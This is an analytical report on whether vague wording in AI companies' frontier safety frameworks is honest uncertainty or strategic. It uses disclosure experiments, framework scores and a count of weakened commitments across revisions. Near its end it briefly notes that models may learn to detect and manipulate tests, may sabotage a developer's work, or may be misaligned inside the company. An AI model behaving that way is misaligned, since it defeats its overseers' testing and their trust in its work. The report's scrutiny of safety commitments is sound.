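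A sender can have a conflict of interest without being selfish. Serra Garcia, van Damme and Potters, in *Hiding an inconvenient truth*, study a game in which two players decide in turn whether to contribute to a shared project. Only the first player knows whether the project's value is low, intermediate or high. At the intermediate value, the pair does best if both contribute, but each player would do better by letting the other contribute alone. A second player who cannot tell "intermediate" from "high" will contribute in both cases. The first player therefore has a reason to hide the exact value, and hiding it can leave the pair better off. An AI developer that considers a danger moderate might similarly describe it vaguely so that rivals keep up their precautions.

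In *Spin Doctors*, Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann (2021) measured how well deliberate vagueness works. They recruited 158 people in Munich and assigned each to be a sender or a receiver for 15 rounds, with random partners. In each round, the sender saw a number from 0 to 5, with every number equally likely, and the receiver had to guess it. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more for high ones. Senders couldn't lie, but in one group they could send any range that contained their number, while in the other they had to reveal the exact number or stay silent.

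Suppose a sender has a 2. The most flattering truthful range is "2 to 5". A suspicious receiver will guess 2, because a sender with a higher number would have started the range higher. A naive receiver will guess the midpoint, 3.5. If four receivers in ten are naive, the average guess is 0.4 × 3.5 + 0.6 × 2 = 2.6. The vague message therefore earns the sender 0.6 more than saying exactly 2 would.

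Most senders worked this out. They most often sent the range from their number up to 5, or stayed silent if they had a 0. The exception was senders with a 1, who stayed silent more often than they sent "1 to 5".

Vagueness helped senders who used it well. When senders followed the best strategy for their group, receivers guessed 3.40 on average if ranges were allowed and 2.87 if they were not. Across all senders, the averages were 2.85 and 2.66, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

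### Readers who are not suspicious enough

When receivers in Deversi and colleagues' experiment saw a range or heard nothing, they fell into two clusters, one guessing near the bottom of the possible values and the other guessing the midpoint. On average, receivers in the group where ranges were allowed guessed a quarter of the way up from the bottom, while the true number was only 13% of the way up. Deversi and colleagues classify 57% of receivers as sophisticated, meaning they hardly ever guessed the midpoint, and the rest as naive.

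Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, find that people make the same mistake about silence. Senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information, but many receivers weren't skeptical enough about what was withheld. Unravelling, in which skepticism about silence pushes senders to disclose, was therefore incomplete. Dye's explanation, that a silent manager may have no information to disclose, doesn't apply here because receivers knew that the sender had the information.

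Receivers in the Munich group that allowed ranges improved with practice. Their average guess fell from 32% of the way up the possible values in the first five rounds to 19% in the last five, though it was still too high. But they saw the true number after every round, and Jin and colleagues find that people are insufficiently skeptical specifically when they don't get repeated feedback. Readers of safety frameworks get very little feedback. Years may pass before a model comes near a given threshold, and the public may never learn what the company knew when it wrote the clause. Naive readers of frameworks will therefore learn from experience much more slowly than receivers in this game did.

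Regulators who demand exact statements may get fewer disclosures. When Deversi and colleagues required precision, senders disclosed something 51.5% of the time, compared with 75% without that requirement. Naive receivers still did better on balance, and their average error fell by about a quarter of a point. For all receivers together, the improvement was not statistically significant. It became significant only when Deversi and colleagues excluded senders who had played badly, a test they devised after seeing the data. They defend the test on the grounds that firms have more experience and more at stake than laboratory senders.

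They also warn that an organisation may use vague language to convey that it is uncertain, a case their experiment leaves out. If a regulator forces such an organisation to be precise, readers will become too confident. Requiring a company to publish its range of estimates would avoid this problem better than requiring a single number.

People who are required to disclose information can also present it confusingly. Deversi and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Jin, Luca and Martin in which senders had to reveal their number but could write it as a long sum. Senders with low numbers did so, and some receivers got the sum wrong because they overestimated their ability to work it out. California's requirement to publish a framework does not prevent a company from hiding a weak commitment in a complicated document.

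Companies gain more from deliberate vagueness when readers are naive, which makes it more plausible that a vague commitment is strategic. But a company can also benefit from vagueness when every reader is suspicious. Even if everyone understands that "may consider a pause" promises almost nothing, the company is still free to release its model. The experiments measure what a sender gains by misleading people, but not what a company gains by keeping its options open.

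### What it costs to admit uncertainty

Companies might avoid numbers because they fear a wide range would make them look incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) provides the best evidence on this. It reports four online experiments with 4,249 people in total and a fifth on the BBC News website.

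In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text with a figure about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. One version of the unemployment text gave the number of unemployed people in Britain as 1,484,000. A second version added a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third added only a warning that there was "some uncertainty" and that the number could be somewhat higher or lower. The table gives the average scores across all three topics. Trust runs from 1 to 7, and a higher uncertainty score means the number seemed less certain.

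| Version of the text | Perceived uncertainty | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number alone | 4.14 | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Number and range | 4.78 | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Number and verbal warning | 5.82 | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range had no significant effect on trust in the number or in its source, but the verbal warning lowered both. Across all four experiments, the warning reduced trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations and the range reduced it by 0.15. Effects on trust in the source were smaller, and the warning lowered it in only some of the experiments. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* reports two later studies with the same pattern. Unquantified warnings consistently lowered trust in the information more than ranges did, but they lowered trust in the source in only one of the two studies.

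In a test on the BBC website, 1,531 people read a live article about unemployment. Some saw the rate given as an estimated 3.9%, "between 3.7% and 4.1%". They noticed the uncertainty but trusted the figure and the statisticians as much as the other readers did.

These results make it harder to defend vague language as a way to protect a company's credibility. A company that wanted readers to believe its estimates would do better to publish a range than to say the science is uncertain. But the company might not know this, and openness didn't increase trust in any of the five experiments.

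The comparison is limited, though, because a range around the unemployment rate is unlikely to frighten readers. If a company wrote that its model had a 5% to 20% chance of helping a novice build a biological weapon, readers might fully believe the estimate and still demand that the company stop. Collman and colleagues' argument concerns that reaction, which van der Bles and colleagues did not test. They studied facts about the past and present, and they note that people may find uncertainty about the future harder to deal with.

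The mildest qualifications, "estimated" and "around", did not make a number seem any less certain to readers than the number alone. Égré and Spector's defense of "around" depends on listeners hearing it as a statement about probabilities, and these readers apparently did not, unless they already treated the bare number as approximate. In the second experiment, people who read that the number could be "a lot higher or lower" did not see it as significantly more uncertain than people who read "slightly higher or lower". If phrases like "as appropriate" have as little effect on readers, a company could weaken a commitment with very little loss of trust, but this would need to be tested separately.

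### From the laboratory to a company

The participants in these experiments were individuals playing for small sums. Those in Munich earned about €15 each for 45 minutes. An AI company may have billions of dollars at stake. It may also have lawyers who draft its commitments, a board that reviews them, and rivals who could take its customers if it pauses.

Some of these differences probably make strategic vagueness more common in companies. Deversi and colleagues point out that professional marketers and well-paid lawyers should be better than laboratory participants at choosing what to disclose. They also cite market studies showing that film studios skip advance screenings for critics when a film is poor, and that makers of salad dressing do not volunteer the fat content when it is high.

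Other differences have the opposite effect. Senders in the Munich laboratory were anonymous and changed partners every round, whereas a company faces the same regulators and journalists for years and can lose its reputation. Many of its readers are also specialists, who may be more suspicious than the average participant.

The laboratory games, like the disclosure models, involve facts that already exist, such as a number on a screen, not promises about future conduct. Deversi and colleagues could tell that a range was spin because they had given the sender the exact number. An outsider who reads a vague threshold does not know whether the company had an exact number to withhold.

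## Where the frameworks are precise and where they are vague

An outsider can compare a framework's clauses to see which are precise and which are vague. Honest uncertainty and strategic vagueness would produce different patterns.

Frameworks should be vaguest where the subject is least understood if the vagueness reflects honest uncertainty, and where a precise rule would require developers to give up the most if it is strategic. Clauses therefore fall into four kinds, depending on whether the subject is well understood and whether keeping a precise rule would require giving up much.

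| Subject of the clause | Precise rule would be cheap to keep | Precise rule would be costly to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Well understood | Both readings predict precise wording | Uncertainty reading predicts precise wording; strategic reading predicts vague wording |
| Poorly understood | Uncertainty reading predicts vague wording; strategic reading predicts precise wording | Both readings predict vague wording |

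Many of the critics' complaints concern capability thresholds, which are usually both poorly understood and burdensome to commit to precisely. Vague wording there is about equally likely whether a developer is honestly uncertain or strategically vague, so it is weak evidence for either explanation. The two explanations predict different wording only for subjects that are well understood but burdensome to commit to, or poorly understood but easy to commit to.

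For this sorting, a subject can count as well understood if another AI developer or an older industry has written a precise rule about it, or if setting a rule takes no research, as with how often to publish a report. A rule can count as burdensome if following it could delay a release, require expensive safeguards, or let someone overrule or embarrass the company's executives.

### Scoring the twelve frameworks

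Most of the evidence for such a comparison comes from Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. They scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria from an earlier proposal that adapts practices in aviation, nuclear power and banking to AI. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance, meaning who decides and who checks the decision.

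For each company and criterion, a researcher gave a score of 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A score of 0 meant the framework did not mention the topic, 50% meant it covered the topic moderately well but with important gaps, and 100% meant no improvement was possible. Wording such as "we may consider" scored lower than "we will". Two more researchers then checked all 780 scores for consistency.

Anthropic scored 34% overall, OpenAI 33%, G42 24%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20%, Microsoft and Amazon 18% each, xAI and NVIDIA 16% each, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. The median was 18%. SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which came third. Anthropic has since replaced the version the researchers scored.

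Low scores alone aren't evidence for either honest uncertainty or strategic vagueness, because the standard comes from industries with decades of practice. Stelling and colleagues therefore also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best clause from any of the twelve companies on each criterion. This "peer ceiling" is 54%, triple the median score.

| Area | Peer ceiling | Median |
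|---|---|---|
| Governance | 75% | 20% |
| Reducing risks | 54% | 21% |
| Identifying risks | 47% | 16% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 39% | 17% |

Ignorance shared by the whole field can't explain the gap between 18% and 54%, because for each of those better clauses, at least one company knew enough to write it. For example, Naver, a South Korean internet company, promises to test every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold, but seven of the twelve companies score 10% or less on how often they will test.

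The 54% is probably somewhat too high, though, because taking the best of twelve scores on every criterion also picks up the scorers' most generous mistakes. A clause that suits one company also may not suit another, as with Amazon's pages of detail about its own encryption systems.

The medians are more awkward for the uncertainty reading. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could borrow governance practices from banks and nuclear operators, while good methods of analysing AI risk may not exist yet. If vagueness followed ignorance, a typical company should be much more precise about governance than about risk analysis. The medians are 20% and 17%. (The criteria may be harsher in one area than in another, so this comparison is rough.)

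Almost everything in governance is well understood, so it is easier to see there whether companies are vaguer about commitments that could expose them to criticism. Ten of the twelve companies score at least 50% on their procedures for deciding whether to develop or release a model. Seven score zero on internal audit, the median for a management risk committee is zero, and no company promises to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. A decision procedure sets out how executives should use their power, but an auditor or independent evaluator can show that they used it badly. The companies were precise about the commitment that exposes them less, as we would expect if the vagueness were strategic.

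Some of these omissions may be oversights. Meta and Amazon both score zero even though they are large listed companies with internal auditors, perhaps because whoever drafted each framework didn't think of the audit department.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI score about 25% on average, and the other seven companies average 15%. This counts against the simplest strategic explanation, which predicts that the leading developers would have the vaguest frameworks because precise promises restrict a company most when its models are close to the thresholds. The leading developers may score higher because they have more safety staff to write frameworks and more critics to satisfy. However, a company outside the leading five has the highest score on 16 of the 65 criteria, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that ambitious promises may be easier to make for companies under less pressure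 to carry them out.

### Security, misuse and pauses

The best scores (peer ceilings) are 74% for security measures, which protect a model's weights from theft, and 40% for deployment safeguards, which stop users from misusing it. Both kinds of protection are expensive, but companies have decades of experience with computer security and very little with preventing misuse of a language model. The uncertainty reading therefore predicts more precise wording about security than about misuse, and Stelling and colleagues explain the difference in the same way.

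This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the two highest scores, Amazon's 74% and Microsoft's 49%, belong to companies that sell cloud computing and had already paid for much of the security they described. Anthropic and OpenAI each score 40% on both security measures and deployment safeguards. Meta scores 10% on security measures and xAI scores zero. Developers without a cloud business score the same or lower on security than on deployment safeguards, although the underlying security knowledge is just as available to them.

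Detailed descriptions of deployment safeguards can also hide how little a company has promised. OpenAI describes its safeguards against misuse at length, but calls them "potential safeguards" and does not commit to using them. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the sections on safeguards give no level of assurance, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment".

No company sets a firm numerical standard for these safeguards, such as allowing at most 1% of attempts to get around them to succeed. The measured percentage would depend heavily on which attacks the testers tried, and attackers invent new ones. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July, instead requires the company's filters against misuse to be at least as robust as the first "Constitutional Classifiers" it deployed. Testers can run the same attacks on both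 sets of filters, so a company can commit to this without knowing every future attack.

Most pause clauses use discretionary language, and Stelling and colleagues marked them down for it. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI score 50% for their policies on halting development when safeguards fall short, and the other eight companies score 25% or less.

A pause clause has a trigger and an action, and only the trigger is scientifically difficult. It may be very hard to tell whether a model can help build a weapon, but it is easy to stop a training run or to write "we will stop". If a company says that it "may" pause after its own tests have found the danger and its safeguards have failed, uncertainty about the tests can't explain why it wrote "may" instead of "will". Discretion over whether to pause therefore suggests strategic vagueness, but a vague trigger could equally reflect honest uncertainty.

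Fear of losing the lead to a less careful rival is a serious reason for a developer to want a way out of a commitment, but it justifies stating an exception for that situation much better than it justifies using the word "may".

### Ten clauses

The table applies the test to ten clauses from the five leading developers. The Anthropic clauses are from July 2026. The OpenAI clauses are from its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI clauses are from their 2025 texts, as Stelling and colleagues describe them.

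| Clause | Subject | Cost of a precise rule | Wording | Reading it favors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months | Well understood | Low | Precise | Neither |
| Anthropic names a Responsible Scaling Officer, who decides together with the chief executive | Well understood | Low | Precise | Neither |
| Anthropic lets external reviewers publish criticism, within confidentiality limits | Well understood | High | Precise | Uncertainty |
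| Anthropic delays a highly capable model while it has a "significant lead" | Action well understood, trigger less so | High | Firm action, vague trigger | Strategic, weakly |
| OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | A choice of definition | Low | Precise | Neither |
| OpenAI will "halt further development" at its Critical level | Action well understood | High | Firm action | Uncertainty |
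| Google DeepMind assigns oversight to an "appropriate governance function" | Well understood | Low | Vague | Neither |
| Meta holds workshops to look for new risks, whose "exact format may vary" | Poorly understood | Low | Vague | Uncertainty, weakly |
| xAI has "appropriate information security standards" | Well understood | High | Vague | Strategic |
| xAI "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" | Action well understood | High | Discretionary | Strategic |

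These ten clauses were chosen to cover a range of subjects, so counting how many are vague would prove nothing about the frameworks as a whole. They do suggest that companies differ in where they are precise and where they are vague. Both xAI clauses are vague on matters where other developers have been more exact, and immature science doesn't explain the vagueness in either. Secrecy might explain some of the silence on security, but Amazon names its encryption standards, and that gives little help to anyone planning a theft.

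OpenAI's halt clause is good evidence of honest uncertainty rather than strategic vagueness, but OpenAI expected to revise the framework before any model reached the Critical level. A promise that a company expects to rewrite before it applies is easier to make than the same promise about next month's model, so the clause probably demanded less of the company than it seemed to.

Anthropic's clause on external review is specific in an area where all twelve companies had scored zero. A reviewer may have no financial interest in Anthropic and should not depend on it for revenue or reputation. The company asks for public comments within thirty days and, apart from confidentiality, does not restrict what the reviewer may publish, including complaints about Anthropic's conduct. But the policy requires this full review only when a report omits information an outside researcher would need and covers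 a model that crosses the threshold for automating AI research. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body, can also ask for a review. A separate outside review, conducted about once a year, covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

Google DeepMind's phrase "appropriate governance function" fits neither honest uncertainty nor strategic vagueness. The company knows which committee makes the decision and would lose little by naming it. It may simply want to avoid editing the document after each reorganisation, or a lawyer may have thought the general phrase safer.

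Meta's workshops are weak evidence because the clause describing them omits both the risks and how often people will meet to look for them. Meta could not have listed risks that nobody had identified, but it could have said how often the workshops would take place.

### Precise standards without a duty to meet them

A clause can be precise without binding anyone. A table in Anthropic's policy lists the company's own plans in one column and the safeguards it recommends to the whole industry in another. The company says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

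Some of the definitions in that table are unusually exact. One threshold covers a model that could replace the scarce experts a team would need to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. Footnotes put the number of such experts in the hundreds, set the team's budget in the millions of dollars, and compare the weapon's potential harm with that of COVID-19. Another threshold is met if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress reaches double its earlier rate, plausibly because of automated research. The company admits that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

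Both subjects are poorly understood and potentially expensive, so either honest uncertainty or strategic vagueness would probably have led to vaguer wording than this. A reader can easily infer Anthropic's best guess, and Égré and Spector's example suggested judging vague language by whether readers can do that.

The duties attached to the thresholds are looser. For models that automate research, the industry column calls for security at roughly level 4 on a scale from RAND, a research institute, meaning protection against very capable attackers. In its own column, Anthropic promises ambitious research projects on security, complete logs of important development work and better testing, but not level 4. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework also assigns RAND levels to its capability thresholds and explains why, but presents the levels as recommendations.

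Anyone who applies the two-by-two test therefore has to code both whether an outsider can tell what a standard requires and whether the company must meet it. A company can state a standard clearly and still be free not to meet it. Anthropic justifies that freedom for level 4 security by arguing that if careful developers stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. This reason concerns the disadvantages of being bound, not a lack of knowledge. But a company that openly says it won't be bound isn't using vague language to hide the fact.

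Elsewhere in the same policy, Anthropic attributes the lack of detail to ignorance. It says "we cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" about which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will be enough. It asks developers to make a "strong argument" for safety instead of meeting a fixed list of controls. Anthropic can reasonably say that no one yet knows what such an argument will contain. But it is clear that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer judge whether the argument is strong enough.

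### The case against fixed thresholds

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, makes the competitive argument on behalf of the companies in general. According to Stelling and colleagues, the Forum warned in 2025 that static thresholds could put a developer at a disadvantage if competitors went ahead with weaker safeguards.

This is a good argument for letting a threshold respond to what rivals do, but not for leaving the response vague. A framework could list the safeguards that a rival must lack before the company relaxes its own, specify how far the company may relax them, and require someone to publish the evidence.

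If a comparison with other developers' risks plays a major role in Anthropic's decision to proceed, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report, and the report must explain how the comparison affected the decision. But Anthropic says it will often lack the information to know which competitive situation it is in and will then use its "best judgment", so the clause has no default for cases where the company is unsure.

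Stelling and colleagues think companies may need some way to coordinate, because relative standards could weaken safeguards across the field. A clause that depends on what rivals do is easier to trust when the company also says what it would do if they all agreed to a strict rule.

### Numerical limits in aviation and nuclear power

Regulators in older industries state how much risk they will accept. US aviation guidance for large aircraft requires any catastrophic failure to be "extremely improbable", meaning a chance of about one in a billion per flight hour. Under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1986 safety goals, a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of sudden death from other accidents. The commission's staff also use a benchmark of one core-damage accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation.

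No AI framework sets a maximum acceptable probability for a given level of harm. xAI has a limit of a hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage, and OpenAI defines severe harm, but neither company says what probability of such an event it would accept. Stelling and colleagues give, as an example of a limit that includes one, a 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in economic damage.

Aviation and nuclear power have failure data that AI developers lack. Engineers know how often pumps, valves and sensors break, and investigators have studied accidents for decades.

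The reply is partly right, but the data in those fields are less direct than it implies. A billion flight hours is about 114,000 years, so nobody observes the failure rate of a new aircraft before certifying it. Engineers calculate it from the failure rates of the parts and assumptions about how failures combine. AI developers have far less to put into such a calculation. They can measure how often a filter misses a known attack, but they don't know how attackers will adapt or whether several safeguards will fail for the same reason.

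The missing data are a strong excuse for not publishing a confident estimate of the risk, but a weaker one for not publishing a limit, which a company can choose before it knows how to measure the risk. The absence of a numerical limit favors strategic vagueness as the explanation, because a limit would constrain the company. If it could not show that the risk was below the limit, it would have to stop or admit that it was proceeding anyway.

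However, there is an honest reason to leave the limit out. If nobody can measure the risk to within a factor of a hundred, staff facing a limit of 1% may produce whatever estimate lets them release the model. That would be harder if the developer published a range of estimates and a default action for when the range straddles the limit.

### Too much confidence

Collman and colleagues criticize the frameworks for overconfident wording, which seems like the opposite of vagueness. They examined five texts from December 2023 to March 2025 and inserted the qualifications they thought the companies had left out. For example, where Google DeepMind described safeguards for models that reach a dangerous level of ability, the researchers changed this to models "assessed as" reaching it.

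The added words matter because a test gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. A model that fails a task in testing may succeed after a user retrains it, and a sufficiently capable model may hide an ability from the testers. In its March 2025 text, Anthropic said that a capability threshold "tells us when we need to upgrade our protections". Collman and colleagues reply that a threshold could do this only if the company knew almost for certain whether a model had crossed it.

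Their complaint exposes a flaw in the two-by-two test, in which precision is a sign that a company has nothing to hide. An exact threshold on a poorly understood subject may just as easily be a sign of overconfidence. They would prefer a framework that requires continually updated estimates of the chance that the company will fail to anticipate, detect or contain a dangerous ability. The estimates would not need to appear in the framework itself.

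They also describe an oil industry practice that requires very little failure data. Companies classify a risk as "known" only after someone has formally documented it, along with either a plan to reduce it or an explicit decision by management to accept it. Investigators of accidents and near misses then try to move risks from the "unknown" list to the "known" one. An AI developer could adopt the same rule for highly persuasive models or any other danger it doesn't yet understand. Executives would have to sign for the risk, which would be uncomfortable, but the commitment doesn't depend on better science.

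Anthropic's 2026 text is more modest than the one Collman and colleagues criticised. Anthropic expects to meet its recommended standard for the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work, but says it cannot guarantee this, partly because models may learn to detect and manipulate tests. Anthropic thus admits the doubt its critics wanted it to admit, but in the same sentence it takes on no duty to act if its expectation is wrong.

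### How far the coding can go

The test's main weakness is that the coder has to decide what is "well understood". Protecting model weights from ordinary criminals is well understood, for instance, but protecting them from a determined government may not be. A vague clause about weight security looks strategic if the coder classes the whole topic as well understood, but is uninformative if the coder classes it as poorly understood. A coder who already distrusts a company can unknowingly choose the classification that supports that distrust.

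Ideally, several people would rate each subject and its cost from a neutral description before seeing what any company wrote about it, then publish how often they agreed. Stelling and colleagues published their reasons for every score, which lets readers challenge them. But their reviewers discussed the scores until few disagreements remained, so the final scores don't show how much independent readers would have disagreed. Some of the scores are debatable. For example, xAI's statement that it "may temporarily" shut down a system earned the same 50% as OpenAI's promise to halt development.

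A commitment that looks vague in one of a company's documents may be stated precisely in another. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, and it overlaps with the company's Preparedness Framework. Anthropic also has a separate compliance document.

These scores rate only a framework's wording, and Stelling and colleagues point out that a company may do more than it publishes, or less. xAI promised to share test results but released Grok 4 without the usual report on the model. Companies can rank differently when a rating covers more than the text. Meta scores slightly above Google DeepMind on the text of its framework, but the AI Lab Watch rating, which also counts research and other safety work, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Readers can't tell from a vague clause alone whether the company has a strict internal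 rule or no rule at all.

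## How the frameworks changed from version to version

If a company revises its framework because it has learned something, the revisions should not move in a predictable direction. A forecaster who expects to rate a danger lower tomorrow already has a reason to rate it lower today, so tomorrow's estimate will, on average, equal today's. Learning alone is therefore unlikely to explain why a company repeatedly weakens its framework.

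Suppose a company makes ten independent revisions, and that if it is learning honestly, each is equally likely to weaken or strengthen the text. Of the 1,024 possible sequences, one has ten weakenings and ten have nine, so the chance of at least nine is 11 in 1,024, or about 1%. A strategic company that weakened its text 90% of the time would have a 74% chance of at least nine weakenings. That is nearly 70 times as likely, so a reader who began at even odds would become about 99% confident that the company was being strategic.

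That figure falls sharply if the revisions are not independent. Suppose the ten revisions have only three causes: a new competitor led to five, a new law to four and a change of staff to one. If all the revisions with the same cause go in the same direction, at least nine will be weakenings whenever the competitor and the law both lead to weaker rules. The probability of that is 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% if the company is learning honestly and 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% if it is being strategic. The ratio drops from nearly 70 to about 3.

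### Honest reasons for repeated weakening

An estimate can move in the same direction most of the time even if its average change is zero. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and runs a test that flags 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. The test has an 82% chance of coming back clear, which would lower the estimate to about 1%, and an 18% chance of flagging the model, which would raise it to 50%. The average is still 10%, but a decrease is more than four times as likely as an increase. A series of small relaxations and one large tightening can therefore be honest.

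A developer can also relax its rules without changing its best estimate of a risk. If it puts the risk somewhere between 1% and 20%, it may sensibly write its rules for 20% rather than for its best estimate. Research will usually narrow the range and lower the top of it, which lets the developer relax the rules. Companies had very little to go on when they wrote their first frameworks, so if they started cautiously, we would expect them to relax some rules later.

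A company that relaxes a rule because the danger turned out to be smaller than it first thought must have evidence of that, and it can cite the evidence. If it cites competition or cost instead, or gives no reason, its decision may still be defensible, but not as a correction to an overcautious first draft.

### 306 changes in twelve revisions

The best data on the direction of change come from Zhu, who compared successive versions of the frameworks commitment by commitment. Seven of the twelve developers had published more than one version by September 2026, and Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve of their revisions. A commitment here is any statement in which a company takes on a practice, at any strength from "must" to "may". A change is material if it alters what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who acts, how strong the duty is, what the company discloses, or what follows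 from a result.

Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it, or moved it to a companion document or a non-binding list of recommendations. The companies also added 173 new commitments. The table's last column gives the share of all material changes, including additions, that a reader could not fully identify from the company's account of the revision.

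| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Not fully identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 (October 2024) | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 (February 2026) | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 (April 2025) | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 (September 2025) | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 (April 2026) | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% |
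| Meta 1.1 to 2 (April 2026) | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 version (February 2026) | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% |
| Naver 2024 version to 2.0 (July 2026) | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% |
| xAI, four revisions (February 2025 to June 2026) | 43 | 23 | 22 | No account |

(The rows contain one more strengthening than the total of 306 allows, a small discrepancy in the study itself.)

Weakenings made up 75% of the 306 changes, but the changes are not independent, because one team drafts a whole revision at once, often for one reason. If they were independent, chance could not plausibly explain that share. When each revision counts as one observation, weakenings outnumber strengthenings in nine of the twelve. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, nine or more would do so about 7% of the time. Even that overstates the evidence, since one of the nine is an xAI redraft with a single material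 change.

Counting additions changes the result more. Zhu counts a removed commitment as a weakening but leaves new commitments out when calculating direction. If every addition counts as a strengthening, weakenings fall to 230 of 479 changes, or 48%, and outnumber strengthenings in only six of the twelve revisions. The simplest model of honest learning would predict this roughly even split.

Neither count is quite right, because both give every change the same weight. Adding a promise that a company "may" consult experts counts as one change, and so does removing a promise to stop training, though the second matters far more. Some additions also only restate what the law now requires. The share of weakenings would be much better evidence if someone weighted each change by how burdensome the commitment would be for the company, preferably without knowing which company made the change.

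The timing suggests that fear of fines under California's SB 53 was not the main cause of the weakenings. If it had been, their share should have risen after the law took effect in January 2026, but it fell from 78% in revisions before that date to 72% in those after it. Legal caution may explain particular clauses, but it can't explain why the companies were already loosening their texts in 2024 and 2025.

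Zhu's coding is open to challenge because Zhu was the only human involved. A Claude model did the initial pass, and Zhu then checked 244 of the 710 rows one by one and sampled the rest. Three fresh runs of the model agreed closely on whether a change was material and which way it went, with a Krippendorff's alpha of at least 0.90 for both (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty and agreed with Zhu about as well on both questions. However, all of the coders followed Zhu's codebook, so they could share its mistakes. For example, it counts commitments that moved in both directions at once as weakened, although leaving them out only lowers the weakened share from 75% to 70%.

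Anthropic is one of the companies under study, and its models did the coding. This did not obviously bias the results in Anthropic's favor, since the models coded 103 of its 117 traced changes as weakenings. Across the other companies, they coded 67% of traced changes as weakenings.

### What companies leave out of their accounts

For the eight revisions that came with some account from the company, Zhu asked whether someone reading only that account would learn that a commitment had changed and in which direction. The reader would learn both for 36% of the 392 material changes. For another 34%, the company named the general class of commitment but not the direction or substance of the change. It did not identify the remaining 30%. These unidentified changes are the clearest cases, but the boundaries between the groups are uncertain. The two outside models reached an agreement score (alpha)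 of only about 0.6 on this question, below the usual minimum of 0.667, and an earlier round of coding had put the unidentified share at 53%.

Companies did not fully identify 70% of the changes that weakened their frameworks and 52% of those that strengthened them. Zhu argues that this fits decoupling, where an organisation displays one thing and does another, better than structural secrecy, which would hide both kinds of change equally.

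Most of that difference comes from one company. Google DeepMind did not fully identify any of its 23 weakenings, but it fully identified 11 of its 17 strengthenings. The other companies together failed to fully identify about 65% of their weakenings and about 59% of their strengthenings, a negligible difference given how few strengthenings there were. The gap also nearly disappears when counting only changes that companies did not mention at all, which made up 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings. So companies as a group were more likely to describe a weakening than a strengthening in terms too general to show what had changed, but not much more likely to omit it entirely.

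An unannounced weakening is therefore weaker evidence that a company is being strategic than it may seem. If an honest but careless company overlooked weakenings 52% of the time, and a strategic one left them out 70% of the time, each omission would be only 1.35 times as likely from the strategic company. The same calculation with Google DeepMind's figures gives a ratio of nearly 3, though omissions within one announcement are not independent.

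The twelve-item change log for OpenAI's April 2025 revision discloses the new competitor clause but omits footnote 6. The clause, listed as item 11, allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without similar safeguards. Under footnote 6, a model derived from one below the "High" capability threshold will ordinarily need no additional safety measures. This covers models that OpenAI makes by distillation (training a smaller model on a larger one's output), fine-tuning (further training on selected material) or quantisation (storing the weights less precisely to save memory).

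A company trying to hide its retreats would have left the competitor clause out of the log first, because that clause gives it far more freedom than the footnote does. But critics were bound to notice the clause, so OpenAI lost little by listing it. Whoever compiled the log may have omitted the footnote simply because it looked like a technical clarification.

In 2023 OpenAI promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" for testing its models. The 2025 text has only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation, and OpenAI did not mention the difference in its change log or announcement. This omission is harder to excuse than the previous one, because recognizing the change takes no technical knowledge and the old promise would have helped outsiders check the company's work.

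OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), promised "stronger requirements" for reducing severe risks, but Zhu classes 30 of the 32 changes to existing commitments as weakenings. OpenAI did say openly that it was moving persuasion out of the framework, and the revision also contained improvements. The otherwise critical forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the new treatment of misaligned models inside the company "much better" than the single sentence on alignment in the old text.

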